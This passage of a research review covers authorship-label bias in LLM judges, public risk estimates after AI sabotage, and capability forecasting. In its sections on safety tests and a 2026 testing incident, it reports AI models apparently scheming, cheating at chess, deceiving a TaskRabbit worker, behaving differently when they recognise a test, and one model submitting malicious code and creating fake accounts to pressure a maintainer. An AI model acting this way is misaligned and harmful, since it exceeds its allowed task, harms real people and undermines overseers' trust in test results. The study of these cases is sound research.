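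The models' label effect was 2.5 times as large as people's, and each of the 13 models exceeded the human average. Part of the gap may come from people who overlooked the labels, as many participants in other studies did. But people took about 90 seconds to reach a verdict with labels and 116 without, so the labels clearly influenced how they worked.

Queneau's fame doesn't explain the models' label effect, which was about as large when Haverals and Martin used the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", or "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The effect didn't depend on GPT-4's writing either, since it appeared in the follow-up across 420 texts by 14 models.

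However, all 420 texts were judged against the same 30 passages by one author, and the only task was to match a style. The models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### One feature, two verdicts

The models had to explain their choices, and their explanations often changed with the labels. Mistral Medium 3 described GPT-4's Cockney version as "standard English with occasional slang" under honest labels, but as "more natural and less forced" when it was labeled as human. Overall, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs under honest labels and in 35 of 39 when it carried the human label.

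One exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case *e*. Wright's text follows this rule, while GPT-4's contains nine *e*'s. Models chose GPT-4's text in 11 of 38 runs when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when they were swapped. GPT-4o Mini falsely praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". Language models don't receive individual letters, so they may have been unable to check the rule and relied on the label instead. People chose GPT-4's text less often when it was labeled as human (6 of 33, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled correctly), though this difference could be due to chance.

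To find out how common such reversals were, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations from the follow-up. In each pair, the same model had judged the same two texts under honest and swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of pairs. When a model discussed rule-following both times, its argument switched to supporting the other text in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. Some switches would have happened anyway, because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, but 85% to 97% of the switches favored the text with the human label, which chance would not explain. Three other language models classified the arguments, and at least two had to agree, so the exact percentages depend partly on their classifications.

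In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between pairs of labeled texts, all written by people, and to give a reason. The labels changed many of the choices, but none of the reasons mentioned them. Someone who audits an LLM judge by reading its explanations would therefore miss the labels' effect.

### When the label matters and when it doesn't

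The size of the label effect seems to depend on what the model is judging. Swapping "human" and "large language model" labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 percentage points for stories and 4 for answers to factual questions. Gemini's choices shifted by 22 and 6 points. There were only 100 pairs of each kind, so the shifts for factual answers could be due to chance.

Health advice is factual too, but labels did affect how much models trusted it. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 150 health questions from professionals and from GPT-4o, then showed each answer to eight models under a human label and under an AI label. All eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave higher average trust ratings under the human label, and most of these differences were statistically significant.

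Two of those models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also tested in Nahar and colleagues' study of online comments, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models rated how logical each comment was, and their ratings did not differ reliably between any two labels. The human label, however, made people less critical of faulty arguments. They rated comments with such arguments 3.35 out of 5 under the human label, 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 with no label, while rating sound comments about the same throughout.

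The same models reacted to labels when judging trust but not when judging logic. The two studies used different texts and instructions, but the reason may be that a text's source is relevant to whether it can be trusted and not to whether its logic holds. A label effect on trust is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the lipogram result.

Models may also react to a combination of labels in ways people don't. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article, varying the author's apparent race and gender and whether a note disclosed help from AI tools. They also collected 2,520 ratings from two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. The disclosure lowered ratings from people and from both models, in each case by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* did not find such a penalty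 for AI-assisted scientific papers.

Only the models' penalties varied with the author's race or gender. Without the disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated the article 0.14 points higher for a Black author than for an Asian one, and Qwen rated it 0.13 points higher for a woman than for a man. These advantages largely disappeared when the article disclosed AI help. Cheong and colleagues suggest that training intended to make the models fair had overcorrected, and that its effects were fragile. But a model's ratings vary less than people's, which makes tiny differences easier to detect. People's penalties might vary with race or gender by the same amount without this study being able to detect it.

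### Tests on recent models

Popov ran two experiments in late 2026 on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In the first, the models scored the writing in four of Popov's documents on a scale from 0 to 10. Only the file name changed, for example from "Document_from_ChatGPT" to "Document_from_Sergey". Compared with Sergey's name or a neutral file name, an AI name lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT and 0.20 for Gemini but raised it by 0.12 for Claude. In the second experiment, they scored 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. All three judges scored these texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower with an AI name than with a person's name.

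These averages hide larger shifts that differ between documents. Claude scored an article about chess 0.77 points higher when it was labeled with a rival model's name than when it had a neutral file name, but scored a teaching assignment 0.11 points lower. An organization could therefore test a judge on a few documents, find almost no average label effect, and still give some authors unfair scores.

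The shifts are much smaller than those in the Queneau study, but differences in study design, rather than less bias in newer models, could explain this. Popov's judges scored one document at a time, while Haverals and Martin's had to choose between two, so even a slight preference could decide the result when the texts were close. A file name is also easier to disregard than a sentence about who wrote the text.

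When a language model judges work, the label may identify that work as the judge's own or another model's. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested the effect of such labels on ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model repeatedly picked 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, and the models then rated the sets. The sets contained no prose, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen them. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the description was true. For research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores.

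### Preferring AI text but not the AI label

Other research appears to show the opposite bias. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between products, scientific papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by language models, without labels showing who wrote them. The models favored items with AI-written descriptions more often than people did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data and reports that the five models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

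Better writing could account for some of this. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a preprint of the same study, GPT-4 chose papers with its own abstracts 77% of the time, and human research assistants chose them 60% of the time. This explanation fits the product results less well, since people preferred the human descriptions. However, the human comparison was small, and the people weren't real shoppers.

These results are compatible with a penalty for AI labels because Laurito and colleagues measured the effect of who actually wrote the text, while Haverals and Martin measured the effect of who the label said wrote it. A judge can like the features of AI prose and still lower its score when told that an AI wrote it. Sun and colleagues found both effects in the same judges. Averaged over the two labels, every model trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals', and every model also trusted answers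 more when they had a human label.

Two of the three newer models show a similar combination in Popov's second experiment. The table gives the effects in points on the ten-point scale. The last column shows how much higher or lower a judge scored its own family's texts than expected from the judge's strictness and the texts' quality.

| Judge | AI name instead of a person's | Own family's text, neutral file name |
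|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.11 | +0.34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.12 | −0.28 |

GPT and Gemini favored their own families' writing but penalized AI names. Claude also penalized AI names but didn't favor its own family's writing. Popov used no human-written texts in this experiment, so the results don't show whether these judges prefer AI writing in general.

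A preference for AI text is also different from a model's preference for its own text, for which the evidence is mixed. Żatuchin found that the five older models preferred the same AI descriptions, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Any extra preference was probably below about 4 percentage points. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, discloses that the question bears on its business. Chae and colleagues also found no preference for a model's own selections in blind judging, after adjusting for the selections' quality and excluding two models that gave nearly everything similar scores.

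LLM judges can therefore favor or disfavor AI work depending on whether it is labeled. In the Queneau follow-up, models chose the AI text slightly more than half the time without labels, but only 39.9% of the time with accurate labels. Similarly, a seller who uses AI to write a product description might benefit from an LLM judge's preference for AI text until a disclosure rule requires a label.

### Possible causes

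Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned the penalty from their training text, in which people often criticize AI writing. A second possibility is that they learned it later in training, when people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. If those people favor human work, the model may learn to do so too. Sun and colleagues raise the same concern, but neither team tested it. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same labeled texts before and after this stage.

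Imitation of people doesn't explain all the results. Labels affected models much more than people in the Queneau study, but on faulty arguments they affected people strongly and models hardly at all. Models may instead give too much weight to any extra information in a prompt. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped labels dating factual answers to 1950 and 2025, GPT-4o's choices between the answers shifted by 30 percentage points, compared with 4 points for authorship labels.

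Sun and colleagues also measured *attention* in several models, the weights that determine how much each part of a prompt contributes to the next step of processing. Relative to its length, the label received more attention than the answer, especially when the label was human. But a meaningless placeholder received the most attention, so attention is a poor measure of how much a label affects the rating.

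### Hiding the source from the judge

The simplest remedy is to remove names, disclosures and file names before the judge sees the work. Sun and colleagues recommend blind judging, and Popov suggests scrambling the information attached to a file. Everyone's work needs the same treatment, because a missing label can also lower an author's score. In Popov's experiments, files with a person's name scored higher than files with a neutral name.

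Laurito and colleagues found a preference for AI prose even without labels, so removing the label won't remove that preference. Style and hidden watermarks may also reveal the source. Chae and colleagues say researchers still need to establish whether withholding authorship reliably prevents the bias across different kinds of evaluation. Some systems, such as those that ask a model to improve its own draft, can't easily withhold authorship.

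Popov also suggests averaging scores from several models. This could cancel out shifts that differ from judge to judge, but not a penalty they all share, like the one for AI names in the second experiment.

Organizations can measure the label effect in their own model judges by submitting the same work under different labels and comparing the scores. Popov's first experiment collected 10,944 scores for about $36. The check is harder to run on people because they may remember the work, whereas a model can judge it afresh in a new conversation.

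## Public and expert estimates of risk from AI

A risk estimate, unlike blame, is about future harm. It covers how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, and how many other people or systems might cause it. Suppose an office assistant deletes a client's files to hide a missed deadline. Readers who learn that the assistant is an AI might think it more likely to do the same again, imagine more clients losing their files, or distrust every other AI in the office.

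Judgments of blame can also differ from judgments of risk. Someone who thinks an AI has no free will may blame it less than a person for deleting the files and still consider it more dangerous, just as people don't resent a car for having faulty brakes but consider it unsafe to drive. The experiments on blame for crashes are therefore a poor guide to whether labels distort estimates of risk.

### From one AI to all AIs

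*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether one bad act changes people's opinion of a whole group. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely assistants of the same kind were to do various bad things, such as breaking the law after an authority figure had told them not to.

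In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows how likely they thought each group was to act badly, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | After ordinary act | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
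| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the second experiment, one AI's sabotage lowered participants' opinion of all AIs, but one person's sabotage barely affected their opinion of people. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. In the first experiment, participants' opinion of both groups fell, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Between the experiments, the team named the assistant, widened the groups, and asked everyone about both AIs and humans. They can't tell which of these changes mattered, but the wider groups are an obvious candidate, since "humans in general" includes everyone a participant has ever met.

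"Double standard" refers only to how far participants' opinions moved. Even after the sabotage, they thought AIs in general were less likely to act badly than humans in general. It can also be reasonable to learn more from one AI than from one person. If someone has dealt with ten AIs and a thousand people, all well behaved until now, one bad AI is a tenth of their evidence about AIs, while one bad person is a thousandth of their evidence about people.

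Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, on what Longoni's team calls *algorithmic transference*. When an AI made a wrong decision in a government welfare program, people thought worse of other AIs with similar jobs. A person's wrong decision had less effect on opinions of other people. Participants seemed to think algorithms are more alike than people are. The groups were narrow both in these experiments and in Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, so the two findings are in tension. They may differ because Longoni's team studied mistakes, while Manoli and colleagues' experiment involved sabotage.

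### When one failure is evidence about others

Copies of one AI model are more alike than people are. They have the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, so they share faults, as self-driving cars that run the same software do. Shared faults affect how severe a failure is, even when the average number of failures is the same.

Suppose 1,000 employees each have an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake on a given day. About 10 will make one, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model do the same work, and each day there is a 1% chance that the files contain something that makes every copy fail. The average is still 10 failures a day, but on 99 days out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining day all 1,000 copies fail. It is therefore fair to expect a worse disaster from the AI. Real cases fall somewhere in between, because copies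 receive different instructions and their output is partly random.

The inference is weaker for the same model in another product, where it may have different tools and safety filters, and weaker again for a later, retrained version. Models from different companies share no weights, but they learn from much of the same text by similar methods and may develop similar faults. A chatbot's sabotage is hardly any evidence about a weather-forecasting program. "AIs in general" covers all of these, so participants who lowered their opinion of the whole category probably lowered it too much for some systems. The experiment can't show how much too far they went, because nobody knows the correct rating for such a mixed group.

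### Misuse and misalignment

An estimate of future harm from an AI also depends on what caused the previous harm. If the AI stole because a criminal told it to, the problem is *misuse*, and the danger depends largely on who can use the system. If the AI chose theft as the way to fulfill an innocent request, the problem is *misalignment*, and any user could trigger it.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 British and American participants a story in which an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user. The user either orders the hacking, asks only for money, or mentions a political ambition that leads the AI to seek money and influence on its own initiative. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and the user each caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

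| Who decided what | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose goal and method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |
| Average | 73 | 60 | 65 | 62 |

Participants held the user more responsible for misuse and the AI more responsible for misalignment, so on average the two appear about equally to blame. Participants also rated the AI 13 points higher than the user as a cause, on average, but this gap isn't a label effect, because the AI always did the hacking and the user only talked to it.

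Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Participants rated the human hacker as more of a cause than an earlier group had rated the AI hacker, both when the hacker followed explicit orders (84 against 62) and when hacking was the hacker's own idea (93 against 80). The researchers think people see humans as freer to refuse. But the two groups were recruited separately, with average ages of 45 and 38, and participants weren't randomly assigned between them, so the groups may differ in other ways that affected the ratings. The story with the human hacker is also less plausible, since few people would rob a bank on a chatbot's instructions.

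Participants rated the AIs in the last two versions of the original story almost identically for causality, blame and how well the AI could have foreseen the harm. In one version, the AI takes a criminal shortcut to carry out a request. In the other, it decides for itself to seek influence. This similarity is the most interesting result for risk, because the two AIs pose different dangers and the second could be harder to contain. Participants may still have thought the second AI more dangerous, but nobody asked them what it would do next.

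### How people explain an AI's bad behavior

How people explain a failure should affect whether they expect another. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025), 28 people without specialist knowledge discussed language models in general and then judged seven invented conversations. In one, an AI locks an employee out of all leisure activities for 48 hours to make them meet a deadline. In another, an AI sends military advice to senior officers because it considers the commander's approval unimportant.

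Only about a third of participants mentioned bad behavior when describing what the models are and how they use them. Their complaints were mostly about everyday problems, such as false information or an assistant that kept appearing uninvited and felt "very needy". One person had received confident but incomplete instructions for jump-starting a car. Participants criticized much more when they judged the seven invented conversations. In each one, they objected to some failure to do the job or some socially inappropriate behavior.

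People could read the same conversation and reach very different estimates of risk. Someone who sees the lockout as a malfunction may expect an engineer to fix it, while someone who sees a desire for control may expect the AI to try again by other means. Banks didn't ask for estimates of risk. The study also didn't include a human version of the conversations, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the AI label changes how people explain bad behavior.

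### Two ways to misread a safety test

Experts face the same choice of explanations when they test AI models for dangerous behavior. In a typical test, a model is given a goal and an opportunity to reach it by misconduct, such as blackmail. Researchers then read what the model did and often the reasoning it wrote. Experts can also be drawn to human explanations. Freire and colleagues point out that they, too, describe AI systems in terms that assume the understanding or agency in question.

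Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against reading human motives into such tests. They compare research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs, and that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

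Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the evidence for scheming. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as cheating, but the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and those might have been bad moves.

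They also suggest a useful control for experiments in which a model is told to finish a task no matter what but is also told to shut down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers as much over desserts as over shutting down, its wavering over shutdown is weak evidence of a drive to survive.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss troubling behavior as imitation or role-play. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose cruelty on stage doesn't predict how the actor behaves elsewhere. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting motive from one fictional scenario, but the behavior still matters because a model with access to real email or software can do real damage while playing a part. A model that acts like a criminal whenever its situation resembles a thriller is dangerous in any real situation that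 resembles one. Imitation may explain where the behavior came from, but not how often it will happen.

Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the danger. They mainly ask researchers to measure how often such behavior occurs and under what conditions, and they reject the argument that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. A cautious person can agree with them and still act early without exaggerating the risk, since even a 5% chance of a catastrophe may justify expensive precautions.

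### The 2026 testing incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where Summerfield and colleagues also worked, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched some safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

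The model's written reasoning referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Readers might conclude either that the model was only playing a game or that it knew the truth and was making excuses. At first AISI could not say "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

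*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations by replaying, without internet access, the moment before the attack. The researchers edited the summary that the model used as its record of the task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

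An innocent mistake about the targets doesn't fully explain the model's behavior, since correcting the mistake didn't change what it did. But the replays don't prove that Mythos 5 acted with full knowledge of the harm. The researchers asked their questions separately from the task, and a model may answer a question correctly without using that answer during a long task. Across the models tested, the models considered harm to real people or systems in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack.

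Järviniemi and colleagues favor a third explanation, *motivated reasoning*, which they define as reasoning that wrongly concludes the model's plan is safe and acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the team identified favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This fits their explanation, but a model trained on many simulated exercises might also make one-sided mistakes out of habit. The team suggests that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Testing this suggestion would require details of the training.

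The replays also illustrate one way to check whether one AI's failure generalizes. Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people, so the problem was not limited to copies of Mythos 5. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

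The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a safety test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. This matters for estimating risk because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test may behave badly in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in tests as important evidence even if the model writes that its surroundings are simulated.

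### Swapping the label on a transcript

None of these studies gave experts the same transcript under a human and an AI label and asked them to estimate the risk. Carro and Lagnado came closest, but their participants were not experts, and they judged past events in stories that differed in more than the label.

To run such an experiment, researchers could collect records of computer work, written as brief notes and commands that either a contractor or an AI agent could plausibly have produced. For each record, half of the experts would be told that it came from a contractor and the rest that it came from an AI agent, as in the design proposed for mathematical proofs. Some records would show troubling behavior, such as disabling a security check to finish on time.

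| Question for the experts | Why the label might reasonably matter | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| In how many of 100 similar tasks would this worker do it again? | AI agents and contractors may differ in consistency | Give the worker more such tasks in a simulated office |
| How much damage would one repetition do? | It shouldn't if both have the same access and speed | Work out what that access allows |
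| How many of 20 other workers would do it? | Copies of one model are more alike than contractors | Give 20 others the same task |

The question about damage would be the cleanest test of bias, much like asking judges to set compensation for identical injuries. For the other two questions, a difference in answers between the labels wouldn't prove bias, because the true rates may differ. If an AI agent repeated the act in 30 of 100 tasks, experts who predicted 60 would have overestimated the risk, and those who predicted 5 would have underestimated it. Researchers could then check whether experts who mentioned role-play in their written explanations tended to guess too low, and whether those who mentioned motives tended to guess too high.

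The question about other workers needs two AI versions, one about copies of the same model and one about models from other companies. Experts who gave the same answer to both would be treating all AIs as one group, and the results for other companies' models would show whether that was correct.

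## Capability forecasts and changing standards for AI

People who forecast what AI will be able to do in a few years usually start from something they have seen it do. They judge how good that performance was, guess what else the system can do, and project its improvement toward some standard of success. Judging work more harshly because an AI did it could affect any of these steps and make the forecast too low. People can also credit AI with abilities it lacks, which would make the forecast too high.

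### From one answer to other abilities

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The 18,972 responses covered 79 tasks, from high school chemistry to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer. A program trained on the responses predicted an average 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The stronger reaction to wrong answers resembles algorithm aversion, but people may react the same way to another person's mistakes.

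Some revisions were mistaken. Participants who saw a model solve an economics problem about saving became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama 2 70B solved the economics problem and failed the arithmetic one. Such misjudgments can make a better model less useful. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognizes the first model's limits uses it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. If the same user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

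To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the abilities of eight models with what people would expect of them. GPT-4 matched expectations best if users relied on a model whenever they were more than 50% confident in it, but worst if they required 99% confidence. The second result is fragile because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the team used predicted beliefs and 500 sampled pairs of questions rather than watching people use the models.

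A smaller experiment in the same paper compared expectations about models and people. Participants knew that the answers came from a mixture of humans and AI systems, but not which were which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, or expected it to be wrong, they were correct more often if a human had given it. This is a source effect, since nobody saw a label. It suggests that the rules people use to generalize work better for other people than for language models. However, the experiment covered only chemistry questions and one kind of logic puzzle, and the human answers came from only 15 people.

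One such rule is that abilities go together. The rule is sensible for people, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

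Dreyfuss and Raux studied a related rule, that anyone who fails an easy task will also fail a hard one. They found that people lowered their estimate of an AI's accuracy more after it made a mistake on a task humans find easy than on one they find hard. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) describes this as projecting human ideas of difficulty onto a system to which they don't apply.

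The rule can lead people to underestimate or overestimate a model. Someone who has watched a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may underestimate its mathematics, while someone who has watched it solve a competition problem may trust it too much with simple counting. Two forecasters who have seen the same model do different tasks could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it.

People don't always act on the rule, though. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

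Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But participants who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The results make a true difference of 5 cents or more unlikely. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept strange patterns of failure if the patterns are easy to learn. Their example is a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else. The tool in their experiment failed in an obvious pattern, whereas a general-purpose chatbot's failures are harder to predict.

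### Expecting AI to choose as people do

He and colleagues studied choices that have no right answer. Their participants first made decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategic games. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a user, and earned a bonus if they came close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the participants' own average choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual participants' predictions also leaned toward their own choices.

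The team describes both errors with one formula:

*predicted AI choice* = *ρ* × *own choice* + (1 − *ρ*) × *average human choice* + *r* × (*actual AI choice* − *average human choice*).

Here *ρ* is the degree to which people project their own preferences onto the AI, and *r* is the share of the real gap between AI and human choices that they anticipate. An accurate prediction requires *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose people on average put $40 out of $100 into a risky investment, an AI would put in $80, and one participant would put in $60. With *ρ* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.25, the participant expects the AI to invest (0.2 × 60) + (0.8 × 40) + (0.25 × 40) = $54, which is $26 too low.

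Participants with more experience of AI did not make better predictions. Overall, participants predicted other people's choices more accurately than GPT-4o's, although they projected their own preferences onto people about as strongly as onto GPT-4o. These errors are closer to anthropomorphism than to anthropocentric bias, because participants assumed AI was more like people than it is. The errors matter more for forecasting how AI agents will behave than for forecasting what AI will be able to do.

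### Comparing oneself with AI

"Human level" is a common milestone in forecasts, and people's idea of it may depend partly on how they rate themselves. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports 11 experiments with 6,801 participants. In most of them, participants saw identical creative work labeled as made by either a generative AI or another survey participant. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could have done better.

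| Work | AI label | Human label | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about an antidepressant | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Pencil drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem by Robert Frost | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Short story about rain | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |

The question is partly about the quality of the work, so some of the difference may be an ordinary AI disclosure penalty. Reich and Teeny had everyone in the cartoon experiment write a caption to test whether the confidence was justified. Participants who had seen the AI label rated their own captions as funnier than those who had seen the human label did (3.52 against 3.16), but three assistants who didn't know which label each writer had seen rated the two groups' captions about the same. The experiments in the table had no unlabeled group, so the AI label may have raised people's confidence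 or the human label may have lowered it.

The label also affected people's willingness to write. After reading the story about rain, 23.5% of those who saw the AI label agreed to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of those who saw the human label. Nikolova and colleagues found that fewer people contributed a slogan after seeing an AI label, but their human label described a marketing professional, who is a less natural rival than a fellow survey participant.

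The label had no detectable effect on confidence when the text was a factual paragraph about rain (3.05 against 3.03). If people underrate AI relative to themselves mainly in creative work, their forecasts about AI writing novels would be less accurate than their forecasts about AI summarizing facts. Reich and Teeny didn't ask for forecasts, so this is a guess. In two further experiments, describing the author as more authentic or emotionally deep lowered participants' confidence with both AI and human authors, which suggests that opinions of AI's creativity can change.

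### Do people raise the standard when AI meets it?

A forecast can also go wrong because the standard changes. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. In 2023, Santoro and Monin gave the same name to a slightly different finding, which they summarize in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In four experiments with nearly 5,000 people, participants read about advances in AI, read about another topic such as trees, or read nothing. They then rated how essential various traits are to being human.

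Participants who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think AI lacks, such as having beliefs or a personality. They didn't give lower ratings to traits that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language. They were rating what it means to be human, which is a different question from whether a machine is intelligent, so someone can consistently think that friendship is central to human life and that an AI is brilliant at physics.

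*Moving the Goal Posts* reports a similar shift in how people judge human art. After ChatGPT's release, people in art discussions on Reddit and critics on the website Artnet gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI. Because other things changed in the art world over the same period, the research also included an experiment. When rating a human-made sculpture, participants who had first evaluated an AI-made one gave such criteria more weight than those who saw only human-made sculptures.

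A change like this may be reasonable. When few people could produce a polished image, polish was good evidence of an artist's skill. Once anyone can generate one in seconds, a critic learns less from polish and may look for other signs, such as what the artist was trying to do. The critic would be biased, though, to deny that the AI image is polished or to claim afterward that polish never mattered.

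### The mathematicians' statement

A dispute in mathematics is a more demanding test. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, criticized AI companies for using famous open problems as benchmarks. They didn't deny that AI can solve major problems (Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*), but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The timing could make it look as if they had devalued proofs just as machines became good at them.

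But the distinction is decades old. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994, in a passage quoted by Collas (2026), that "what we are producing is human understanding." Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, quotes Thurston's remark that mathematicians aren't trying to fill a "production quota" of theorems and should measure success by whether people think more clearly. Thurston was describing the work of human mathematicians, so this standard wasn't invented to exclude language models.

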